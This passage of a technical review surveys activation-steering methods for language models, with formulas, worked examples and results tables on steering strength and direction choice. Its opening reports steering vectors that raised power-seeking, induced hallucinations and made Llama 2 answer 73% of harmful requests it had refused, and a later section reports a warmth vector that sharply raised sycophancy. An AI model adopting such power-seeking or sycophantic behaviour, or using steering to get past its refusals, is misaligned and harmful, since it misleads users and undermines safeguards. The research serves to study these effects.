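GPT-4 rated open-ended answers from 1 to 4 for how strongly they showed the behaviour. For power-seeking, Llama 2 averaged 1.67 unsteered, 2.38 with the vector added and 1.20 with it subtracted. The vector for accepting changes that would make the model less helpful, harmless and honest had a much smaller effect, raising the average from 1.50 to 1.62. With the hallucination vector added, the model wrote that NATO was a rock band with members from 30 countries.

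The largest effect was on refusals. Llama 2 answered none of the harmful requests unsteered and 73% with the BiPO vector added, while two kinds of mean-difference vector had no effect. Subtracting the BiPO vector also cut the success rate of an automated attack from 16% to zero. The training pairs matched long, compliant answers with a handful of stock refusals, so part of the margin could have come from length or from making those few phrases unlikely. But GPT-4 judged whether the new answers helped with the request, and neither greater length nor avoiding stock refusals would be enough to make an answer helpful.

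The comparison with contrastive activation addition changed both the objective and the data, since one method used answer letters and the other used whole answers. The second mean-difference baseline, computed from free-form texts, partly addresses this problem. Accuracy on 1,710 MMLU questions was between 45.4% and 46.0% with four persona vectors and 45.9% without steering, and differences this small are within sampling error.

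### Choosing among 32 relationship-seeking vectors

A low training loss isn't enough to determine which layer to use or when to stop training. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, had to choose both carefully because they planned to expose thousands of people to the steered model. They wanted a vector that made a chatbot act warmer and more eager for a relationship by a controlled amount.

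Researchers trained 32 vectors with the BiPO loss on the 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1, using 15,896 examples and eight H200 GPUs. Three language models wrote the conversations, and another filtered them for quality. Many examples continued a conversation whose earlier replies were warm or cold, so that the vector would work whatever the tone of the earlier replies. The candidate layers ranged from 5 to 23 in the small model and from 9 to 41 in the large one, with checkpoints after 10, 15 and 20 passes through the data.

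Kirk and colleagues chose among the likelihood-trained vectors in two stages. They first measured perplexity and the log-likelihood gap on 245 held-out examples, at strengths from −20 to 20, and found that the models remained stable between −2 and 2. They then generated answers with the candidate vectors within that range. GPT-4o scored the answers for relationship-seeking and coherence and ranked answers at different strengths against each other, producing 1.2 million scores in all. The researchers looked for vectors with the best trade-offs between a steep response to strength and little loss of coherence, and chose the one with the highest equally weighted sum of the two measures. That vector was trained for 10 passes at layer 31 of the 70-billion-parameter model.

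A calibration study with 297 people confirmed that perceived relationship-seeking rose linearly with steering strength, without a clear trend in coherence between −1 and 1. Scores on most of 12 standard benchmarks also stayed within 2% to 5% of the unsteered model's in that range. But the average score on tests of sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, rose from 36.9% at a strength of −1.5 to 88.6% at 1.5. The loss had no term to prevent this, and if the warmer answers in the training pairs were also more agreeable, widening the gap in likelihood between the paired answers would have encouraged it.

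### The two ratios compared

| | Ratio over activations | Ratio over texts |
|---|---|---|
| What the method raises | $\log p_+(h) - \log p_-(h)$ at one layer | $\log p_v(y_+\mid x) - \log p_v(y_-\mid x)$ at the output |
| Data | Labelled examples, which need not form pairs | Desired and undesired answers to the same prompts |
| Compute | One forward pass per example, then a small fit | Many forward and backward passes through the later layers |
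| How it can rise without the intended change | The activation leaves the support, or moves in a way that later layers ignore | Both texts become less likely, or the gain comes from length, style or words the model never reaches |

Training a vector on output texts takes much more compute than computing a mean difference. For the power-seeking vector, Cao and colleagues went through 642 pairs 20 times, which takes 25,680 forward and backward passes. A mean difference over the same pairs would take 1,284 forward passes. Both methods still take little compute in absolute terms. RePS, for example, needs a few minutes per concept. The compute for the text-based method grows mainly with the size of the model and the number of vectors one has to try.

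Training on texts doesn't reward changes to the activations that the later layers ignore, but the BiPO loss depends only on the difference between the changes in the two texts' log-likelihoods. If steering takes the desired text from −42 to −50 and the undesired one from −40 to −57, the margin is 9 and the loss is 0.34, as in the worked example. Yet the desired text has become about 3,000 times less likely, and the probability has shifted to texts outside the training data. RePS guards against this for improbable concepts, because its large $\beta^+$ rewards the desired text's own likelihood.

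Both losses can also fall with little change in what the model writes, because the likelihood of each token is computed given the earlier tokens of the supplied text. Suppose the desired answer begins with "No", which the model gives a probability of 5%, and steering makes the rest of the answer much likelier without changing the probability of that first word. The margin grows and the loss falls, but the model still starts with some other word 95% of the time, and in those cases it doesn't reach the part that steering made likelier.

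## What happens to the output as the activation is pushed further?

A linear log-ratio keeps rising however far the activation moves in the direction that increases it, so it gives a direction but no stopping point. Researchers usually try a range of strengths and keep the one that works best. The effect on token probabilities helps explain why moderate strengths work and large ones ruin the text.

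### From an activation to token probabilities

The model computes its token scores by rescaling the last token's final activation to a standard size and multiplying it by a matrix $W$ with one row per token. Softmax then exponentiates the scores and divides each result by the total. If steering changes the score of token $z$ by $\Delta(z)$, the token's probability therefore goes from $p(z)$ to

$$p'(z) = \frac{p(z)\,e^{\Delta(z)}}{\sum_{z'} p(z')\,e^{\Delta(z')}}.$$

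For every kind of intervention, adding 1 to a token's score makes it about 2.7 times as probable relative to tokens whose scores stay the same, and adding 5 makes it about 150 times as probable. For a small step, $\Delta(z)$ is proportional to the steering strength $\alpha$. For a larger step, it depends on how the remaining layers process the altered activation, and there is no general formula.

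### Exponential reweighting

*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* obtains a formula by leaving those layers out. Its simplified model gives each context $c$ its own freely trainable activation $h_c$ and computes the token scores as $Wh_c$, without rescaling. The steering vector is the mean difference between $q$ desired contexts, $C_+$, and $q$ undesired ones, $C_-$. Because the scores are linear in the activation, adding $\alpha v$ raises each token's score by $\alpha$ times the difference between its average scores in the two sets. If the model has also learned its training data perfectly, the scores equal the true log-probabilities up to a constant for each context, and the constants cancel in the softmax. The result is

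$$p_\alpha(z\mid c) = \frac{p(z\mid c)\,e^{\alpha M(z)}}{\sum_{z'} p(z'\mid c)\,e^{\alpha M(z')}}, \qquad M(z) = \frac{1}{q}\left[\sum_{i\in C_+}\log p(z\mid c_i) - \sum_{i\in C_-}\log p(z\mid c_i)\right].$$

$M(z)$, which the paper calls the token's log-odds, is an average log-likelihood ratio. It measures how much more probable the token is after desired contexts than after undesired ones. A token with a typical probability of 2% after desired contexts and 0.1% after undesired ones has $M = \log 20 \approx 3$. In this model, a mean difference between activations therefore acts on the output as a likelihood ratio between tokens.

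The formula requires only linear scores and perfect training, but further assumptions ensure that steering favours the right tokens. The vocabulary is assumed to split into separate groups, one per concept, with each context containing tokens from only one group. Each token is also assumed to have a fixed probability after any context of its own concept and a lower fixed probability after any other context. Then $M$ is positive for the target concept's tokens and zero or negative for the rest. The paper describes these assumptions as unrealistic, since real contexts mix concepts and abstract concepts rarely correspond to a fixed list of words.

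### Why a concept word can peak and give way to repetition

Suppose the concept is joy and the model is choosing among three tokens. "Ecstatic" has a probability of 0.01 and $M = 3$, "happy" has 0.19 and $M = 2$, and "the" has 0.80 and $M = 0$.

| Strength $\alpha$ | "ecstatic" | "happy" | "the" | Both joy words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 19% | 80% | 20% |
| 1 | 8% | 58% | 33% | 67% |
| 2 | 27% | 68% | 5% | 95% |
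| 3 | 51% | 48% | 0.5% | 99.5% |
| 4 | 74% | 26% | 0.04% | 99.96% |

Differentiating the formula shows why "happy" rises and then falls:

$$\frac{d}{d\alpha}\,p_\alpha(z) = p_\alpha(z)\left(M(z) - \overline{M}_\alpha\right),$$

where $\overline{M}_\alpha$ is the average of $M$ over all tokens, weighted by their current probabilities. A token gains probability as long as its $M$ is above this average. But the average itself rises with $\alpha$, because probability keeps flowing toward tokens with a high $M$. It starts at 0.41 in the example and reaches 2 at a strength of about 1.69, where "happy" peaks at 70%. From then on "happy" loses ground to "ecstatic", the only token that never peaks.

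If the model's next-token probabilities were the same at every step, the chance that the next three tokens were all "ecstatic" would rise from one in a million without steering to 41% at a strength of 4. Strong steering can therefore lead to repetition. A test that only checks for the concept's presence would not detect this, because the joy words' combined probability keeps rising with steering strength.

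The best strength also depends on the prompt. Suppose another prompt makes both joy words ten times less likely initially, with probabilities of 0.001 and 0.019. The probability of "happy" then peaks at a strength of about 2.5, and is only 33% at a strength of 1.69.

The same model also gives the effect of steering on the rest of the output, measured by the cross-entropy of ordinary text (the logarithm of its perplexity). At a small strength $\alpha$, steering raises the cross-entropy by half the variance of $M$ times $\alpha^2$. The variance here is 0.68, so a strength of 0.1 raises the cross-entropy by about 0.003, while the joy words gain about three percentage points. Doubling a small strength roughly doubles the gain but quadruples the increase in cross-entropy, so weak steering does relatively little harm for what it gains. The paper interprets its theorem as showing that steering necessarily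 harms performance. Strictly, this applies only to a perfectly trained model on its own training data, where no change could lower the cross-entropy.

### How far real models follow the formula

*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* then tested these predictions on eleven models, from a one-layer network with 9 million weights to Qwen 3 with 8 billion. The vectors covered 12 concepts, including joy, evil, lying and mathematics, and usually came from 500 texts with the concept and 500 without it. For each plot, the researchers picked the eight tokens that were most probable at a strength of 200 and traced their probabilities back to a strength of zero. As the strength increased, most of these probabilities rose, peaked and fell, while a few kept rising. With the joy vector, the most probable tokens included "happiness", "joyful" and "laughter".

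A rise and fall in probability is fairly weak evidence for the formula, since many other ways of shifting probability between tokens would also produce it. A more specific prediction is that the tokens with the highest $M$ eventually dominate the output. This held when the vector was added at the last layer but generally not at intermediate layers, where most steering takes place, as expected if the formula stops holding once later layers process the change. Steering at early layers often favoured tokens unrelated to the concept.

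The researchers also sampled 32 replies to each of 12 prompts at every strength and had Gemma 3 12B judge whether the concept was present. The share of replies with the concept mostly followed an S-shaped curve, as predicted, though less cleanly for difficult concepts such as lying. Some curves dipped in the middle. In one case, the judge had counted words like "cold" and "sad" as evil at low strengths, and stricter instructions removed most of the false early rise. In other cases, punctuation marks became the most probable tokens and the text degenerated.

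To choose a steering strength, the paper proposes first finding the largest value before the output collapses onto a few tokens or stops depending on the prompt. The next step is to find the strength up to that value that maximises the presence of the concept while keeping the rise in cross-entropy below a set limit. This still requires a search, but over a smaller range.

### Angle, length and the far limit

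In the simplified model, cross-entropy would grow without limit as the steering strength $\alpha$ increases. In real models it levels off, because transformers rescale activations before each attention step, each feed-forward network and the computation of token scores. The later layers therefore add updates of limited size however large $\alpha$ is, and a large enough $\alpha v$ dominates the sum. The final scores then approach $W$ times the rescaled $v$, which doesn't depend on the prompt, so the next-token distribution approaches the same limit for every prompt.

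Separating the activation's angle from its length makes the approach to this limit easier to follow. Adding a steering vector that is at right angles to the activation and $R$ times as long turns the activation by $\arctan R$ and multiplies its length by $\sqrt{1+R^2}$. For $R = 1$, the activation turns 45 degrees and becomes 1.4 times as long. For $R = 4$, it turns 76 degrees and becomes 4.1 times as long. Since the turn can never exceed 90 degrees, increasing $R$ further mostly adds length.

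The rescaling before the output removes the extra length, but by then the length has already reduced the later layers' influence on the output. Each of these layers takes a rescaled copy of the activation as input and adds an update of about the usual size to the original. If the activation is four times as long, the same update turns it only about a quarter as far. This may be why Aparin and Gaintseva found that an activation's length affects the stability of steering even though its angle carries most of the concept. Rotation adds no length, but it can still turn the activation so far that little of the prompt's information is left.

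### Steering as a shift in log-belief

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, describe steering at the level of concepts instead of tokens. They compare it with in-context learning, in which examples in the prompt change a model's behaviour. In their account, the model holds a belief about whether a concept applies, for instance whether it should answer as a psychopath would. Examples in the prompt are evidence for the concept, and steering changes its prior probability. With $N$ examples and a steering strength of $\alpha$, the log-odds of the concept are

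$$\log\frac{P(\text{concept})}{P(\text{not concept})} = a\alpha + b + \gamma N^{k}.$$

Here $b$ is the prior log-odds without steering, $a$ is the amount each unit of strength adds, and $\gamma$ and $k$ describe how much the examples contribute. An ideal Bayesian learner would have $k = 1$, with every example adding the same amount. Language models gain less from each additional example, so $k$ is below 1.

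The linear term follows from the assumption that a linear probe can read the belief from the activation. If the log-odds are $\theta^\top h$ plus a constant, adding $\alpha v$ to the activation raises them by $\alpha\,\theta^\top v$ for every prompt. A change of prior would also add a constant to the log-odds, but so would a fixed amount of extra evidence. The experiments therefore support the additive form but can't show that steering acts specifically on a prior.

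Because the terms add, steering and examples can replace each other. The concept becomes more likely than not when the log-odds pass zero, which happens at

$$N^* = \left[-\frac{a\alpha + b}{\gamma}\right]^{1/k}$$

examples, as long as $a\alpha + b$ is negative. With the made-up values $b = -6$, $a = 2$, $\gamma = 1$ and $k = 0.5$, an unsteered model needs 36 examples. A strength of 1 reduces this to 16 and a strength of 2 to 4, while a strength of −1 increases it to 64. The change in behaviour can be sudden. With 16 examples in the prompt, the probability of the concept is 12% without steering, 50% at a strength of 1 and 88% at a strength of 2. A moderate amount of steering that seems harmless with a short prompt could thus tip the model's behaviour when the prompt already contains many examples.

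Bigelow and colleagues tested this on five personas that models normally avoid, including psychopathy, narcissism and moral nihilism. Each persona had 1,000 statements, and the model had to say whether it would make them. They used mean-difference vectors at 33 strengths and 25 prompt lengths, from 0 to 128 examples, and sampled 100 prompts for each combination. They fitted the four parameters to average behaviour and predicted the results at strengths left out of the fit.

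| Model and task | Correlation with held-out behaviour | Correlation for the crossover point $N^*$ |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, five personas | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, five personas | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Gemma 2 9B, five personas | 0.97 | 0.97 |

The correlation was also 0.98 for Llama 3.1 70B, which needed far fewer examples to adopt a persona. It was 0.96 for learning swapped sentiment labels and 0.87 for traits the model readily shows anyway. These are strong results for a four-parameter formula. However, the held-out strengths mostly lay between fitted ones, and the formula can't make predictions for a new concept without measurements of that concept.

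In the persona results, steering within a moderate range raised the share of persona-matching answers across the whole set of statements, although the persona's answer was "Yes" for half of them and "No" for the other half. Fixed token factors cannot explain this, because multiplying the probability of "Yes" by the same factor for every statement would help on one half as much as it hurt on the other. The later layers must therefore have combined the persona with the content of each statement.

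For Llama 3.1 8B, the formula held only at steering strengths between −3 and 3 for three of the personas and between −1.5 and 1.5 for the other two. At greater strengths, the share of answers matching the persona moved toward 50%, even with very long prompts, whereas the formula predicts it will approach 0% or 100%. This may be because extreme steering makes the output independent of the prompt. The model would then give the same answer to every question, and that answer would match the persona half of the time. Steering had no clear effect on the behaviour of another model, Phi-4-mini.

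### The smallest move that reaches a target probability

If the log-odds rise linearly, one can calculate the strength needed for each activation instead of searching for it. Zhang, Wang and colleagues do this with a method called GCAV in *Controlling Large Language Models Through Concept Activation Vectors*. To reduce toxicity, they train a logistic probe on activations from prompts that ask for toxic and non-toxic text. The probe's log-odds of toxicity are $\theta^\top h + b$, and they move the activation $h$ along $v = \theta/\lVert\theta\rVert$ by the smallest amount that brings the probability of toxicity down to a target $p_0$.

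Moving by $\varepsilon$ along $v$ changes the probe's log-odds by $\varepsilon\lVert\theta\rVert$. Setting the new log-odds equal to those of the target gives

$$\varepsilon = \frac{\log\frac{p_0}{1-p_0} - b - \theta^\top h}{\lVert\theta\rVert}$$

if the probability is above $p_0$, and $\varepsilon = 0$ otherwise. With $\lVert\theta\rVert = 2$ and a target of 1%, an activation with log-odds of 3 (a probability of 95%) moves by −3.8. One with log-odds of −1 (27%) moves by −1.8, and one with log-odds of −5 stays where it is. The target supplies the stopping point that the linear log-ratio lacks, but someone still has to choose it. Targets of 1%, 0.1% and 0.01% look similar, yet each requires a further move of the same size.

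To control several concepts at once, the method minimises the sum of the absolute strengths while requiring every probe to reach its target. These constraints account for each vector's effect on the other concepts' probes. When Zhang and colleagues raised the target for sports in film reviews, the text became more about sports, while its formality and sentiment stayed fairly stable. With Activation Addition, raising the strength for sports hardly changed the topic but did change the formality and sentiment.

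On the 1,000 most toxic prompts in the test, the average toxicity score of Llama 2 7B Chat fell from 0.181 to 0.123. Training the probe only on prompts whose replies had turned out as intended lowered the score to 0.088, but perplexity rose from 13.7 to 21.3. Activation Addition reached 0.162 with a perplexity of 34.1. The two methods differ in direction as well as strength, so it is hard to tell how much the calculated strength contributed. That strength was only weakly correlated with the prompt's toxicity (0.23 and 0.15 for the two versions). The result may also be far from the probe's target, because the probe measures the activation and not the reply.

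### A strength that depends on context

Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, learn the rule for the strength from example texts. Their method, CLAS, takes a fixed unit direction $d$ from a probe and replaces the activation by

$$h' = h + (c^\top h + c_0)\,d.$$

CLAS computes the steering strength at each layer as a linear function of the activation $h$, using that layer's own vector $c$, called a sensing vector, and number $c_0$. Setting $c$ to zero gives ordinary steering with a fixed strength for each layer. GCAV's formula is also linear in $h$, so CLAS could reproduce it by setting $c = -\theta/\lVert\theta\rVert$, except for GCAV's rule that leaves some activations unchanged.

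CLAS differs in its training, which starts with all sensing vectors at zero and adjusts them so that the steered model assigns a high likelihood to desired completions. It uses no undesired completions, so the objective is a plain likelihood rather than a ratio. For each task, CLAS needed only ten prompts with completions, plus 50 to 200 labelled prompts for the direction.

Hsu and colleagues tried the method on 11 tasks, such as answering in Chinese or French, writing C++ and reasoning step by step. The prompts didn't mention the task. Across four models with 1 to 70 billion weights, CLAS did better than a fixed strength on nearly every task. Its average was also higher with each of three ways of finding the direction, including the mean difference. Each task had only 50 test prompts, so small differences on single tasks may be noise, but the averages are more reliable.

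A strength that changes with context can also change sign within a reply. In one example, Llama 3.1 8B filled in a structured record with a text and two new versions of it. With CLAS, the model copied the original unchanged and made one version more positive and the other more negative. A fixed strength would have pushed all three in the same direction.

On several tasks, CLAS worked with a random direction or a single coordinate in each layer, although usually less well than with a probe's direction. The sensing vectors can evidently learn part of the task themselves, so good results with CLAS are weaker evidence that $d$ represents the concept than good results at a fixed strength would be.

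### Gates from Gaussian log-likelihoods

Even with a well-chosen strength, ordinary steering changes every coordinate of the activation, including those that already look as they should. Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues (2026), in *GAPS*, use a log-likelihood ratio to leave such coordinates alone. They fit two Gaussians to each coordinate $h_i$, one to the desired examples and one to the undesired ones, and compute

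$$r_i(h_i) = \log\mathcal{N}(h_i;\mu_i^+,(\sigma_i^+)^2) - \log\mathcal{N}(h_i;\mu_i^-,(\sigma_i^-)^2).$$

If the ratio $r_i$ is negative, the current value is more typical of the undesired examples, and GAPS adds that coordinate of the mean difference, scaled by $\alpha$. If $r_i$ is positive, GAPS leaves the coordinate unchanged.

For example, suppose a coordinate has a mean of 1 among desired activations and −1 among undesired ones, with variance 1 in both. A value of 0.2 has $r_i = 0.4$, so it stays unchanged. A value of −0.3 has $r_i = -0.6$, so with $\alpha = 3$ it moves by 6 to 5.7, far beyond the desired mean. The gate prevents unnecessary changes, but it doesn't stop a coordinate from moving too far. It can also change the direction in which the whole activation moves. If the mean difference is $(2,1)$ and the gate closes for the second coordinate, the activation moves along $(2,0)$,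 which is 27 degrees away from the mean difference.

A second gate permanently excludes coordinates that barely separate the desired and undesired examples. For each coordinate, GAPS estimates the probability that a random undesired example has a higher value than a random desired one. With 700 examples in each set, it keeps a coordinate only if this probability is below about 0.39 or above about 0.61.

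GAPS works on top of methods that decide for each token whether to steer. CAST switches steering on when the activation aligns with a chosen direction, and DSAS scales steering by a probe's output. On Gemma 3 4B, 6.52% of continuations were toxic without steering, 3.52% with DSAS, and 0.48% with DSAS and GAPS together, with a similar limit on how much ability the model could lose. The two gates' separate effects on CAST were less consistent. In this table, toxicity is the percentage of continuations that were toxic. Concept presence is a percentage of its unsteered value, averaged over seven concepts, such as "football" and "cloud", that the steering was meant to remove.

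| Gates added to CAST | Toxicity, Gemma 3 4B | Toxicity, Qwen 3 1.7B | Concept presence, Gemma 3 4B | Concept presence, Qwen 3 1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.70 | 3.56 | 64.7 | 66.8 |
| Separation between the sets | 2.78 | 3.20 | 69.9 | 62.4 |
| Gaussian log-likelihood ratio | 3.06 | 2.16 | 46.4 | 61.8 |
| Both | 2.14 | 2.12 | 49.5 | 61.4 |

Fereidouni and colleagues credit most of the improvement to the likelihood ratio. That fits three of the four columns, but for toxicity in Gemma the simpler gate helped more by itself. Steering with DSAS also slightly lowered Gemma's perplexity on Wikipedia sentences, from 16.06 to 15.76, so steering doesn't always make ordinary text less predictable. Under the quadratic cost formula, a perfectly trained model could not improve this way on its own training data.

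Hsu and colleagues found that DSAS did no better than a fixed steering strength, whereas Fereidouni and colleagues found that it clearly improved on one, but the two groups measured different things. CLAS's tests scored success on prompts where steering was always wanted, so a gate that sometimes weakens steering could do little to improve the score. The toxicity tests also counted damage to unrelated text, which a gate like DSAS or the support gate in COBRAS reduces by not steering that text.

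## Does the direction that best detects a concept also steer it best?

Every rule for setting the strength takes the direction as given. For Gaussian activations with a shared covariance, the log-likelihood ratio rises fastest along the discriminant direction, and no other score separates the desired and undesired sets better. Steering by this ratio therefore assumes that the direction that best detects a concept also steers it best. Li and colleagues' intervention worked better with mean differences than with probe weights, which casts some doubt on this assumption. Later tests have mostly strengthened that doubt, although mean differences don't always work best either.

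### Why a detector can make a poor steering vector

A detector has to separate two sets of activations despite everything else that varies among them, so it helps to subtract any disturbance that another coordinate measures. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) describes how this affects brain research, where scientists often use classifier weights to infer which sensors pick up a mental process. In the paper's simplest example, one sensor records the signal of interest plus a heartbeat, $x_1 = s + d$, and another records only the heartbeat, $x_2 = d$. Since $x_1 - x_2 = s$, the best classifier has the weights $(1,-1)$, so the second sensor's weight is as large in magnitude as the first's, although the second sensor records none of the signal.

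Now let the two sensors be two coordinates of an activation, with truthfulness as the signal and formality in place of the heartbeat. More truthfulness moves the activation along $(1,0)$, and more formality moves it along $(1,1)$. Using the detector's weights as a steering vector adds

$$(1,-1) = 2\,(1,0) - 1\,(1,1),$$

which amounts to two units more truthfulness and one unit less formality. The detector's score is unaffected by formality, but a push along its weights changes formality all the same. *Navigating Neural Space* (2022), which applies this analysis to concept directions in neural networks, points out that the "noise" a detector cancels includes the signals of other concepts.

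### From the discriminant back to the mean difference

Haufe and colleagues call the weights that extract a signal a filter, and the direction in which the signal appears in the data a pattern. For a single filter $w$, the pattern is

$$a = \frac{\Sigma_h w}{w^\top \Sigma_h w},$$

where $\Sigma_h$ is the covariance of all activations, desired and undesired together. It combines the covariance within the sets, $\Sigma$, with the gap between their means, $\Delta\mu = \mu_+ - \mu_-$. If a share $\pi$ of the examples is desired, then $\Sigma_h = \Sigma + \pi(1-\pi)\,\Delta\mu\,\Delta\mu^\top$. Multiplying this by the discriminant direction gives

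$$\Sigma_h\,\Sigma^{-1}\Delta\mu = \left(1 + \pi(1-\pi)\,\Delta\mu^\top\Sigma^{-1}\Delta\mu\right)\Delta\mu.$$

The bracket is just a number, so the pattern that belongs to the discriminant filter is the mean difference.

In a second example, the means are $(1.5, 0)$ and $(-1.5, 0)$, and both sets have the covariance

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 1.02 & -0.30\\ -0.30 & 0.15\end{pmatrix}.$$

The second coordinate has the same mean in both sets, so it gives no information by itself. Yet the discriminant direction is proportional to $(1,2)$, which gives the second coordinate twice the weight of the first. The noise in the two coordinates is negatively correlated, so adding them cancels part of it and raises the share of correct classifications from 93% to 99%. With equally many examples in each set, $\Sigma_h$ has 3.27 in place of 1.02, and multiplying it by $(1,2)$ gives $(2.67, 0)$, which is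 again the direction of the mean difference. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) illustrates the general trend that the filter turns further away from the pattern and becomes more accurate as the noise becomes more correlated.

The identity describes how the two sets differ, but it doesn't determine which direction steers better, because that depends on how the later layers use the activation. If they respond only to the first coordinate, a step of length 1 along the mean difference changes that coordinate by 1, while a step of the same length along the discriminant changes it by 0.45. But the later layers receive the same noisy activations as any detector, so training may have led them to compute something like $h_1 + 2h_2$. In that case, the discriminant step changes the result by 2.24 and the mean-difference step changes it by 1.

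### A comparison at equal side effects

In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Afshin Sadeghi and Daniel Becker tested both directions and a range of directions between them:

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}\Delta\mu.$$

As before, a larger $\lambda$ brings the direction closer to the mean difference. The researchers expressed $\lambda$ as a multiple of $\tau$, the average variance per coordinate within the sets, because $\tau$ is about 0.01 in one of their models and several thousand in another. The 13 values of $\lambda$ ranged from $\tau/1000$ to $1000\tau$, with the mean difference as the end point.

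The models were the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B. The main tests used one layer a little before the middle of each model. The truthfulness directions came from half of the 817 TruthfulQA questions, and the sentiment directions came from half of 2,000 Yelp reviews. The other halves were used for testing.

For truthfulness, the study measured the steering effect as the change in the log-likelihood of the true answer minus that of the most likely false answer. For sentiment, the prompt was the first 24 words of a review followed by "Overall, the experience was", and the effect was the change in the log-odds of eight positive words, such as "great", against eight negative ones. Both measures are ratios over texts, or close to it, so the study tests whether the direction that raises the ratio over activations fastest also raises the ratio over texts most.

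A direction can look effective just because it disturbs the model more. Sadeghi and Becker therefore compared directions at strengths that produced the same side effect, measured as the average KL divergence between the unsteered and steered next-token probabilities on 200 unrelated Wikipedia sentences. Suppose that at equal strength one direction raises the margin by 0.3 with a divergence of 0.002, and another raises it by 0.2 with a divergence of 0.0005. Small divergences grow with the square of the strength, so doubling the second direction's strength brings its divergence to about 0.002. It then raises the margin by about 0.4, compared with 0.3 for the first direction.

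The common level was the divergence that the mean difference caused when the steering vector was a tenth as long as the activation, or a hundredth as long in Gemma. Steering at this level is gentle, and on truthfulness it raised the probability of the true answer relative to the best false one by a factor of 1.4 to 1.8.

### The best detectors were not the best steering directions

Detection worked best near $\lambda = \tau$ in all six combinations of model and concept. There, a random example with the concept scored higher than a random example without it 96% to 98% of the time, compared with 60% to 89% at the mean difference. Steering worked best closer to the mean difference, at values of $\lambda$ between $10\tau$ and $316\tau$.

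Detection and steering differ most clearly in Gemma. Its mean difference for truthfulness ranked only 60% of example pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing, yet it steered almost as strongly as Qwen's. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) also reports a case in which the two sets overlap considerably along the line between their means, although a linear classifier separates them fairly well.

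The next table gives each direction's steering effect as a percentage of the mean difference's, with both compared at the same level of side effect. "Best on other data" is the direction that steered best on one half of the test data, with its effect measured on the other half. The columns for matched texts come from a control experiment in which detection and steering used the same kind of text.

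| Concept and model | $\lambda=\tau$ | $\lambda=\tau$, matched texts | Best on other data | Best on other data, matched texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness, Llama | 21% | 29% | 101% | 104% |
| Truthfulness, Qwen | 25% | 19% | 110% | 108% |
| Truthfulness, Gemma | 64% | 130% | 107% | 187% |
| Sentiment, Llama | 76% | 22% | 131% | 103% |
| Sentiment, Qwen | 79% | 34% | 156% | 131% |
| Sentiment, Gemma | 100% | 54% | 127% | 99% |

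For truthfulness, the best detectors steered much less strongly than the mean difference in the main runs, and no intermediate direction clearly outperformed the mean difference. For sentiment, the best detectors (at $3\tau$ in Llama and Qwen) steered about as well as the mean difference, and an intermediate direction steered 27% to 56% more strongly.

Much of that gain seems to arise because the sentiment directions were computed from the first 120 words of each review, while steering acted on a shorter prompt with a different ending. When Sadeghi and Becker computed the directions from the steering prompts themselves, the gain disappeared in Llama and Gemma and shrank to 31% in Qwen. The best steering direction was still closer to the mean difference than the best detector was in all six combinations. In Llama, however, the best sentiment detector moved from $3\tau$ to $32\tau$, so the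 best detector and the best steering direction were closer together than before.

The percentages for Gemma's truthfulness with matched texts are high for a different reason. Removing an instruction from the prompt cut the mean difference's effect from 0.56 to 0.19, which makes any other direction look better by comparison.

The researchers repeated the comparison at ten depths in each model, which gave 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. In 59 of them, the best directions for steering were closer to the mean difference than the best directions for detection, although the two ranges partly overlapped in four of the 59. The exception was an early layer of Llama where the mean difference did not steer truthfulness at all. The advantage of intermediate directions was less consistent. It appeared for sentiment at every layer where the mean difference worked, but for truthfulness at only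 some of those layers. These comparisons used the unmatched texts, so they do not show that the sentiment advantage would remain with matched texts.

Rotating activations instead of adding to them produced the same ranking of directions in the four combinations where rotation could reach the required side effect. Rotation also made intermediate directions look better for truthfulness, but it used a gate that, for those directions, opened more on the task than on the neutral sentences. Those directions therefore received a larger intervention on the task for the same measured side effect.

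### What makes the detectors weak

Most of the pattern follows from assuming that only the component of the steering vector along the mean difference changes the behaviour. The effect of $w_\lambda$ relative to that of the mean difference is then the cosine between the two directions, multiplied by the ratio of the strength of $w_\lambda$ to that of the mean difference at the same side effect. At the detector end, the cosines were 0.25 to 0.46 and the strength ratios were only 1.3 to 1.5. A cosine of 0.3 and a ratio of 1.4, for example, predict 42% of the mean difference's effect. Across the 14 directions, predicted and measured effects had correlations of 0.91 to 1.00.

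The calculation underestimates the effect of intermediate directions on sentiment in Llama and Qwen. At $100\tau$ it predicts 112% and 119% of the mean difference's effect, but the measured values were 129% and 151%, so some of the push perpendicular to the mean difference must also have helped.

A partial correction for covariance could help because mean differences also pick up accidents of the data. Consider three coordinates. The first carries the concept, the second carries a topic that happens to be more common in the desired set, and the third is a quiet coordinate that is useful for cancelling noise. Let the gaps between the means be 1, 1 and 0.1, and the variances 1, 100 and 0.01, with no correlations. Scaled so that the first entry is 1, the directions are:

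| $\lambda$ | Concept | Accidental topic | Quiet coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very large (mean difference) | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| 0 (discriminant) | 1 | 0.01 | 10 |

A moderate $\lambda$ removes most of the topic without putting much weight on the quiet coordinate. The full discriminant removes nearly all of the topic but moves the activation mainly along the quiet coordinate. This may be part of what happens in Gemma, whose mean difference has a large component that helps neither detection nor steering. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) uses a similar idea. Its method chooses a subspace using the covariance within the sets and keeps only the part of the mean displacement that lies in it. To test the method, the researchers planted an irrelevant topic in the examples and measured how closely the steering vector aligned with that topic.

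### Transfer between models and steering toward "I don't know"

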